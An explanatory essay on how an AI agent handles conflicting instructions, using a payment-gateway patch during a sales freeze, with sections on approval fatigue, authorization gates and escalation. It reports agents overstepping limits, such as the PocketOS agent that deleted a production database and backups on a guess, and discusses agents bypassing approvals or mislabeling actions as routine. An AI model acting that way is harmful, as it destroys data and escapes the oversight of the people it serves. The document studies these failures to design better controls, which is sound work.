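In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it hit an obstacle and deleted a storage volume to get past it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent later wrote "I guessed" that the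 deletion would affect only the staging copy, and "I didn't verify". As with the Replit agent, the reply is weak evidence of how the model reached its decision. But the assumption was false, and a read-only check might have shown that.

Leaving a flaw open can also do irreversible harm if thieves copy customers' card details. An agent that leaves the flaw open until Tuesday because it is unsure has in effect guessed that no attack will come before then. The argument against guessing therefore justifies only a short delay to get an answer.

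Acting first can be better than asking when a mistake is easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that weighs acting against asking, and may act at once if it is confident enough of what the user wants or if the user can easily correct it afterwards. An agent could therefore patch a test copy of the gateway without asking first. On the real gateway, a correction would come too late for customers whose payments had already failed.

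Developers often ignore this difference when they test agents. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that most tests score agents on finished tasks, so an agent gets full marks for a lucky guess and may get none for asking a justified question. They cite research on web agents in which graders gave zero both to an agent that held back and to one that leaked a user's credit card. Training agents to do well on such tests would encourage guessing. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cancelled a flight before detecting a contradiction in the instructions for rebooking it.

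### Whether anybody can answer

The person who knows the missing fact may not think to mention it. Tang, Fan and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played users assigning a task to an agent. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. When a language model played the user, only 7% of its replies left the fact out, so experiments with simulated users can make asking look more useful than it is.

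The agents also chose their questions poorly. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of the facts that made no difference to it. The researchers told participants to answer only questions about a specific thing, so "Any other constraints?" was supposed to get no information, while asking when a particular vehicle had to return would get the answer. People at work usually volunteer more, but "When did one node last carry all the traffic?" is still a better question than "Is it safe to patch?"

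The same experiment gives a reason to show people a whole plan before carrying it out. With the human participants, one model's first plans were impossible in 33% of sessions. After people rejected plans and the model revised them, the figure fell to 8%. The agent had not yet acted on the rejected plans, so it had nothing to undo.

Even if nobody knows whether the gateway's switch works, the agent does not gain the right to decide. Somebody still has to judge whether the risk of an outage is acceptable, and the chief operating officer can do that without knowing how the switch will behave.

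### What a question costs

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate this in *Value of Information*. The agent estimates how good the outcome would be if it took the best action now, and how good it would be on average if it asked first and then took the best action for each possible answer. The difference is the value of the question. The agent acts when no question's value outweighs the burden of asking it.

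This example uses invented figures for the gateway. An outage costs $2m, and if the agent patches without checking, the switch has a 15% chance of failing and causing one. A breach costs $20m, with a 0.1% chance of one for every hour the flaw is open. Asking takes two hours and reveals whether the switch works. If it works, the agent patches. If it doesn't, the agent uses an interim measure, which costs $50,000 in blocked payments, staff time and remaining risk.

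| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now without checking | 15% × $2m | $300,000 |
| Leave the flaw open until Tuesday | 8.3% × $20m | about $1.7m |
| Ask first | (2 × 0.1% × $20m) + (15% × $50,000) | $47,500 |

Waiting until Tuesday leaves the flaw open for 87 hours, from 09:00 on Friday to 00:00 on Tuesday. The chance of a breach in that time is 1 − 0.999⁸⁷, or 8.3%.

The answer to the question reduces the expected loss from $300,000 to $7,500, so it is worth $292,500. The two-hour delay costs only $40,000, but that cost grows with the risk of attack. If the hourly risk is r, the delay costs 2 × r × $20m, which reaches $292,500 when r is about 0.73%. Above that rate, patching without checking has a lower expected loss than asking. A gateway at that level of risk would have a 47% chance of a breach by Tuesday.

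At the original risk of 0.1% an hour, asking is better than patching blind if the answer takes less than about 14.6 hours. An agent that has already been waiting should consider only how much longer the answer is likely to take.

Asking isn't worth it if the switch has less than about a 2% chance of failing, so it is risky to let the agent rely on its own estimates. An agent that put the chance of failure at 1% when it was really 15% would decide not to ask. Dong and colleagues' method has this weakness because the language model estimates the probabilities itself. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but the experiments covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, and mistakes in them harmed nobody.

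The researchers also set the stakes, giving ten points for a correct diagnosis and one for correctly guessing an animal. At the gateway, somebody has to set a priority by deciding that a breach is ten times as bad as an outage. If the retailer valued a breach at $3m instead of $20m, even leaving the flaw open until Tuesday would have a lower expected loss than patching blind.

The calculation leaves out several things:

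- **Incomplete answers.** If 43% of replies lacked the necessary fact, and each new attempt took another two hours, the agent would need 1.75 attempts on average. Asking would then cost about $78,000, which is still far less than $300,000.
- **Other failures.** The patch could be faulty, or the restart could stop the warehouse even if every payment goes through.
- **Changes in the risk.** The chance of an attack can jump when somebody publishes code that exploits the flaw.
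- **The size of the worst loss.** An average treats a 15% chance of losing $2m as no worse than a certain loss of $300,000. That is reasonable for a large retailer but not for one that a $2m loss would bankrupt.

### When attackers move within hours

Two hours may be too long if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the average time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning attacks begin on average about a week before the patch is available. In 2018 the average was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Rapidly Weaponize Critical Oracle WebLogic RCE, Honeypot Study Finds* (2026) reports that when code for exploiting a critical flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software became public in January 2026, attackers tried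 it on a decoy server the same day.

Other figures suggest less urgency. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them by the day of publication, but the median delay from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The total was also equal to only 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period. Garrity's delay figure is not directly comparable with Google's, because Garrity's is a median measured from publication and Google's is an average measured from the patch. Neither gives the hourly risk to a particular gateway. A two-hour delay probably makes little difference for most flaws, but the risk could be well above 0.73% an hour for a machine on the internet with a flaw that anyone can exploit using published code.

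At a risk of 2% an hour, the two-hour delay would cost about $800,000, so patching without asking would be much better than asking first. But the agent could instead apply the interim measure immediately for $50,000 and ask about the patch afterwards. If the measure works as soon as it is applied, this is cheaper than asking first whenever the risk is above about 0.11% an hour, which is only slightly higher than the risk in the original example. Fast attackers are therefore a good reason to block the route of attack quickly, but they do little to justify gambling on the switch. If the sales-weekend rule is a freeze, though, the agent needs permission even for a firewall rule, and that permission is most useful if granted before the attack begins.

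### Approvers who stop reading

Asking is useful only if the person who answers thinks about the question. People who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading carefully, which is called approval fatigue, and an approver who is tired enough is guessing just as the agent would have been. People may also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

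Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval fatigue. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with this check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects.

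These rates would undermine the case for asking at the gateway. Suppose the approver has a 13.6% chance of checking the switch and otherwise clicks "yes". The expected loss from asking is $40,000 for the delay, plus 13.6% × $7,500 and 86.4% × $300,000, or about $300,000 in total. That is the same as patching blind. If the chance of checking is only 5%, the expected loss rises to about $325,000, and the retailer would do better if the agent did not ask.

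Approvers are not always to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. After the November outages, Amit Shah told Forlini of a similar weakness in how people approve patches. Letting users write their own standing rules may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 148 actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead under such rules, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

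Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. Many of these overrides are probably correct. One medical centre found that 92% of its alerts, which averaged 48 per admission, were clinically insignificant. It redesigned the system to send 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily. According to research cited in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians' acceptance falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

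Automation bias can affect even an expert who reads the request. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

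*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in pathology. Experts abandoned a correct judgement because of bad AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate is lower partly because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. The experts had also made their own estimates before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra work. A manager who receives the message "Safe to restart, approve?" on a sales weekend is under pressure, has been given a recommendation and would need to do extra work to check it.

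The evidence supports asking rarely, and about things that matter, rather than never asking. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they show that people read plans more critically than commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, so fewer approval requests need not mean less supervision. A question such as "Did the switch work under full load this year?" also needs a substantive answer, which a tired person cannot give by clicking "yes".

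An automated check may catch a destructive command more reliably than a tired person does, but it cannot grant an exception to the sales-weekend rule unless somebody has given it that authority. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When an agent should act without asking

If the agent has a compatible plan, it already has the facts and authority it needs and can go ahead. In an emergency, it may not have time to find one. It is then right to act without asking if someone entitled to make the choice has already made it for that kind of emergency, and the agent can recognise the emergency from facts it can verify.

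For example, the chief operating officer might decide on Thursday that the agent may block the vulnerable route if CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities over the weekend. The agent could do this at once, even if up to 2% of payments failed, but would then have to tell the security team. If the flaw appeared in the catalogue on Saturday night, the agent could act without guessing what she would prioritise or permit. A looser instruction, such as "use your judgement in a serious emergency", would leave the agent to decide what counts as serious and how many payments the retailer can afford to lose.

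A long record of approvals does not give an agent permission for future actions. Even if the platform team has approved 50 restarts in a row, the agent does not have permission for the next one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than because they trust the agent more.

The hardest case is an emergency that nobody planned for. Suppose the logs show card details leaving the gateway at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, nobody answers the agent's alerts, and the agent has no authority to block anything. A human administrator might disconnect the gateway and defend the decision on Monday, and many employers would be grateful. People may want an agent to do the same.

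There are two reasons not to allow it. An agent learns of the emergency through logs and messages, which an attacker may be able to fake, so anyone who could fake a convincing theft could make the agent close the shop. A company may also use the same model to manage hundreds of systems, so if the model is poor at judging what counts as an emergency, it could cause many outages at once. One administrator's bad judgement usually affects only the systems that person is working on.

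An agent that obeys this restriction will sometimes let a real theft continue when it could have stopped it. Before the weekend, the retailer can make that much less likely by authorising the agent to block the route of attack in defined circumstances and by making sure somebody will answer the phone at night.

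## What an agent should do when it finds a conflict

If the agent cannot find a compatible plan for the gateway, it should leave the nodes unchanged but still attend to the flaw. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to set up agents to stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. It does not describe what an agent should do while waiting for an answer, which could take hours.

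### The procedure

1. **Hold the change.** The agent does not patch or restart either gateway node. It can still download the patch, check that it is genuine and install it on a test copy.
2. **Keep checking.** The agent continues with read-only checks that might settle the case, such as searching the change calendar or measuring traffic.
3. **Reduce the risk.** It takes an interim measure, but only if someone with authority has approved the measure and the agent knows how it will affect the service.
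4. **Ask.** It sends a request to the person entitled to decide.
5. **Escalate.** If no answer comes, it goes to the next person early enough for a reply to be useful.
6. **Record the decision.** It writes down who decided what, on which evidence and for how long the decision holds.
7. **Check again.** Just before acting, it confirms that the approval still stands and that the facts behind it are still true.

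The agent should ask as soon as it knows what to ask, and carry on with its checks while it waits.

Official guidance supports the hold, the request and the record. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends clear approval points for higher-risk work and a way to stop an agent partway through. Researchers have tested the hold and the final check in simulated services. Experiments by Trinh's and Tang's teams showed that agents do better when they ask good questions. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on live patching, so the order of the steps and the timing of the escalation are based on reasoning.

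### Why the hold needs a gate

An agent may fail to see that it should hold a restart, or decide to hold it and then change its mind. A gate is a separate program that passes on or blocks each command from the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that training and instructions reduce the number of unauthorised commands a model attempts but cannot be the only control. A model obeys them usually but not always, nobody can prove how it will respond to every attack, and it leaves no reliable record that anyone checked the rules.

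At the gateway, a gate could work like this:

1. The agent submits the command "restart node 1".
2. The gate looks up whether node 1 is in production and which uptime rules or freezes apply now.
3. It looks for an approval that covers this action, on this node, at this time.
4. It reads the current state of the other node and the level of traffic.
5. It allows the command, refuses it or sends it to a person, and records the reason.

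*Agentao* (2026) describes software with these three outcomes. The software applies some prohibitions before any other rule, and it is designed so that a broad permission does not override a restriction on a particular task. A general permission for the patching agent to restart servers would therefore not cancel a ban on restarting payment nodes this weekend.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on simulated airline bookings. Each gate checked a proposed change against one rule and the current booking. The booking software itself carried out any correctly formatted command, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of its failed tasks, a small model left the booking wrong without triggering an error message. Adding four gates raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same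 gain.

The gates also raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that experiment. They blocked at least one of its commands in 43 of 250 runs, so even a much stronger model still attempted actions that broke the rules. Gates helped little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules. A restart command doesn't normally check a sales calendar, so the gateway is more like the airline test than the retail one.

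The quality of each gate matters. Of the four, the one that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation produced nearly all the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked a command. Another was right only 5% of the time. The gates also let a command through if they crashed. That avoids needless refusals in an experiment, but a crash in a payment system's gate should block the restart and alert somebody. That person needs another way to make an urgent change.

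A gate cannot enforce a ban that is missing from its rules, so the safer default is to send every production restart to a person unless a recorded plan or approval covers it. A gate also cannot make up for a careless approver. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate that confirms an approval exists and uses it up before the command runs, so the agent cannot use it twice. The gate does not check whether the reviewer decided well.

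The agent must also have no way around the gate. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, was interrupted in one region. The Financial Times blamed AI, while Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). A spokesperson told The Stack that Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. On either account, this default did not prevent the interruption. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. For the gateway, only the gate should hold the rights to restart a node, and it should grant them to the agent for one approved restart at a time.

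### Checking again at the last moment

A genuine approval does not always justify the command the agent is about to run. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, it remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Permission to restart one node while the other takes payments should therefore not cover restarting both, and it should lapse if the second node develops a fault.

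Telling the model about such changes helps some models more than others. In the same paper's experiments, timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by two other models. The gate should therefore also make the final check.

Before a restart, the gate has to test whether the facts that made the plan acceptable still hold. Refusing whenever any relevant record has changed since the approval is too crude, as *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows with the example of an agent that plans to put a checked copy of some data into use. A routine audit note and a failed quality check both change the record's version number, but only the failed check makes the plan unsafe. At the gateway, the gate should stop the restart if traffic has doubled, even if no record has changed, but not because someone corrected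 a phone number in the inventory.

### Interim measures compared

While the agent waits for a decision, an interim measure can protect the gateway, but some measures would disrupt the sale more than the patch would.

| Measure | Protection | Service lost at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Block the route of attack at the firewall | Stops attacks that match the rule | None if the rule matches only attacks; otherwise some genuine payments |
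| Switch off the vulnerable feature | Stops any attack that needs the feature | Whatever customers use it for, such as paying with a saved card |
| Isolate both nodes | Stops attacks from the internet, but not an attacker already on the machines | All card payments |

Isolating only one node would leave the other exposed to the same flaw. If an attacker may already be inside, staff also have to coordinate isolation with collecting evidence, as in the triage sequence that Inside Privacy summarises.

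The firewall rule is the best option for the gateway, provided it works. The Hacker News' *Patches Take Weeks, Here's What to Do Until Then* (2026) gives two reasons why it might not: an older, broader rule may let the traffic through, or the attacker may use a variant that the new rule does not recognise. The article promotes a guide to such measures, but both problems are real and an agent can check for them. It can run the proposed rule over yesterday's recorded requests to see whether it would have blocked genuine payments. Once the rule is active, the agent can check that a harmless imitation of the attack fails and a test payment succeeds.

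Red Hat, which sells automation software, describes a system that applies approved containment steps within minutes and undoes them if they disrupt production. If a firewall rule blocks payments, undoing it restores them but reopens the route of attack, so the agent has to alert the security team at the same time.

An interim measure also needs an end date. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend setting and enforcing schedules for installing the patch and for removing the interim measure. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) tells cloud providers to eliminate a flaw in CISA's catalogue by the due date even if they have already made its risk negligible. The retailer does not have to follow that rule, but its security team could reasonably adopt it.

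### What to put in the request

When an agent asks a manager to resolve a conflict, the request should contain everything the manager needs to decide. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which covers how to tell customers about major changes, is a useful starting point. It requires each notice to include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a plan and timeline, an analysis of its impact, and the name and title of the person who approved it. The agent should add the exact wording of both rules, the facts it could not establish, the latest safe time to decide, and what it will do if nobody answers.

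The agent works backwards from the deadline to find the latest safe time for a decision. Suppose the security team confirms that it wants the patch by 09:00 on Monday. The last quiet period before then starts at about 04:00 that morning, and the supervising engineer needs to know the evening before. The agent therefore needs a decision by 20:00 on Sunday.

When the flaw is serious, the agent should give each manager an hour to reply before asking the next. During an attack, minutes would be better. If it instead divided the 57 hours available from 11:00 on Friday equally among three managers, each would have 19 hours, and the second would not hear about the problem until 06:00 on Saturday, after the first quiet period had passed.

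By 11:00 the agent has also received three other answers. The sales department, which wrote the uptime rule, confirms that it forbids interruptions to payments but not changes. The security team has approved a firewall rule, which the agent has tested and put in place. Warehouse staff confirm that caller B releases paid orders and contacts node 1 directly at ten past each hour. The agent then sends this request to the chief operating officer, with copies to the payments director and the security team:

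> **The agent needs a decision on patching the payment gateway by 18:00 today to use tonight's quiet period, and by 20:00 on Sunday at the latest.** The security team's rule is "Patch the payment gateway within three calendar days", confirmed as Monday 09:00, but the sales department's rule is "No downtime on payment services" from Friday 00:00 to Tuesday 00:00. The agent verified today that the patch needs a six-minute restart of each node, that a firewall rule is blocking the known attack, and that the rule blocked no genuine payments in a trial on yesterday's traffic. It does not know whether one node can carry all payments, which staff last tested 14 months ago. Under **option A**, the agent would move traffic to one node in stages at 04:20 on Saturday, then patch the nodes one at a time if that node copes, or move the traffic back if payments start to fail. Some payments could fail for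 up to a minute, and all payments would stop if the working node broke down during a restart. Under **option B**, it would restart both nodes together at 04:20 on Saturday, stopping all payments for six minutes. Under **option C**, it would keep the firewall rule and patch on Tuesday at 00:20, but the security team would have to extend its deadline and the payments director would have to accept the risk that an attacker gets past the rule. May the agent try A, and if the trial fails, should it use B or C? If nobody answers, it will leave the nodes alone, keep the firewall rule in place, and call your deputy at 12:00 and the chief executive at 13:00.

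The agent asks for both decisions in one request so that it does not have to wake the chief operating officer at half past four if the trial fails. It does not recommend an option, since she might accept a recommendation without weighing the risks. If she asks for a recommendation, the agent should give one, explain its reasons, and say how uncertain it is.

### How the case ends

The chief operating officer replies at 11:40. She approves the trial and accepts the risks listed under option A. If the trial fails, she chooses option C, but authorises a six-minute outage if an attack gets past the firewall rule. For that case, the security team extends its deadline to 02:00 on Tuesday, and the payments director, who can accept the risk under company policy, does so in writing. The agent records each answer with its author, time and conditions.

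At 04:15 on Saturday the agent checks that nobody has withdrawn an approval, that both nodes are healthy and that traffic is as low as expected. The platform team's on-call engineer is watching. At 04:20 the agent starts moving traffic from node 1 to node 2.

**If the switch works,** node 2 is carrying every payment by 04:35. The agent's plan now fits its instructions, apart from the breakdown risk that the chief operating officer has accepted. The agent patches and restarts node 1 at 04:40, and the node is back six minutes later. Caller B's next burst of requests succeeds at 05:10. The agent then checks the approvals, the traffic and the patched node again, moves the payments to node 1, and patches node 2 at 05:20. By 05:30 both nodes are sharing the traffic. The agent confirms that the patch is active and removes the firewall rule. It has finished more than two days before the security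 team's deadline, without interrupting payments.

**If the switch fails,** errors start to rise when node 2 is carrying about 60% of the traffic. The agent moves the traffic back to both nodes within a minute and restarts neither. A few customers have to retry their payments, which the chief operating officer had accepted. Under the original rules this is now a genuine conflict, because none of the listed actions satisfies both instructions. The agent follows the decision it already has by keeping the firewall rule and checking every hour for signs of an attack and changes to CISA's catalogue. It finds neither. At 00:20 on Tuesday, after the ban has ended and when the retailer's ordinary uptime target allows an outage, the agent patches and restarts both nodes together. Payments stop for six minutes. The patch is about 15 hours later than the security team first ordered, and everyone who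 had to agree has approved it.

After either outcome, the unrecorded tax report could still fail at the end of the quarter. If it did, the agent's record would show finance staff which change to investigate and when it was made.

### Rules agreed in advance

The chief operating officer had to settle the conflict on one of the busiest mornings of the year, though she could have settled most of it a month earlier. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend planning responses to vulnerabilities in advance because they consider it infeasible to assess every new one from scratch. They also advise organisations to define how staff will decide to switch plans as they learn more about the risk.

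For the next sale, the retailer might adopt these rules:

| Situation | What yields | Who may grant another exception | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw, with a tested interim measure in place | The patching deadline, until the sale ends | Head of security | Keep the measure and patch after the sale |
| Flaw that attackers are using, with no interim measure that works | The uptime rule, for up to six minutes at the next quiet period | Chief operating officer | Patch at the next quiet period |
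| Confirmed theft of card details | The uptime rule, at once | Duty manager | Block the route of attack, even if some payments fail |
| Anything else | Neither | Chief operating officer or her deputy | Hold the restart and keep calling |

Each row has to use facts the agent can verify. "Flaw that attackers are using" could mean a flaw in CISA's catalogue or one the security team has confirmed in writing. "Confirmed theft" should require evidence from two independent systems, since an attacker may be able to fake one log.

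When nobody is available to approve a request, the gate in *AGATE* (2026) refuses it and keeps it for a person to review later. That is a good default for most commands, but refusing a security patch leaves the flaw open, so the default for patches should also specify an interim measure and the next person to call. The second row of the retailer's table instead lets the patch proceed if nobody responds. The chief operating officer approved this in advance when she adopted the rule, so the agent is not treating silence as approval.

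Paperwork can wait in an emergency, but people still have to do it. FedRAMP lets cloud providers make even very large changes during an emergency without notifying customers first. They still have to follow their emergency procedures, tell everyone concerned and supply the missing documents afterwards. The retailer should similarly review each exception after the sale. If the same system keeps needing exceptions, the rule is probably wrong or the system needs a third node.

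Rules also change while an agent is working. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends monitoring agents' constraints and authorisations for changes so there is time to fall back to a safe state. If the sales department extended the ban to Wednesday, the agent should know before 00:20 on Tuesday.

### Hundreds of patches a week

A large company may install hundreds of patches a week, too many for people to answer a request like the one above for each. Red Hat lists human approvals and reviews among the delays that leave machines exposed. The objection is sound even though Red Hat sells automation, because careful approvers would fall behind and tired ones would stop reading the requests.

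The solution is to sort patches before the agent reaches them. FedRAMP's rules for notifying customers sort changes in this way. Providers should not send a formal notice for routine patching, which has no major effect on availability, breaks nothing that customers rely on and needs no executive approval. If an update involves known breaking changes, complex steps or an interruption to service, the provider normally has to notify customers within ten business days after finishing. Only rare, far-reaching changes, such as moving a data centre, require notice 30 business days beforehand. A company could use similar tests to sort its internal approvals, although these rules cover only customer notices.

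Suppose the retailer has 400 patches in a week:

- 300 are for laptops and test machines that can restart overnight.
- 80 are for production systems with a confirmed owner, a recently tested switch and enough spare capacity.
- 20 are for systems with a missing fact or a possible conflict.

The agent can install the first 380 patches under standing approvals, with a gate checking that each system still meets the conditions. If read-only checks settle 14 of the remaining 20, a person has to review only six. At 15 minutes each, that takes an hour and a half, compared with 100 hours for all 400.

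People should set the conditions for each group. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance states that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a change needs human approval. It recommends classifying actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. An agent that classified its own actions could avoid asking for approval by labeling every restart routine.

One decision can also cover many machines. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest putting machines with similar needs into maintenance groups, each with its own plans. If 60 shop servers have the same flaw and the same opening hours, their owner can answer one request for all of them. The agent should still patch a few first. Souppaya and Scarfone advise considering a trial of a few minutes to a few hours before patching the rest, even in an emergency.

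Sorting will sometimes go wrong. The Windows update that changed how servers check logins could have looked routine to an agent that had not read Microsoft's notes. Staff should therefore check a sample of the patches the agent installed without asking, and move a system out of the routine group after an unexpected failure. They should also review requests that turned out to be unnecessary, because a gate as inaccurate as the worst one in the airline experiment would send them 19 of these for every justified request.
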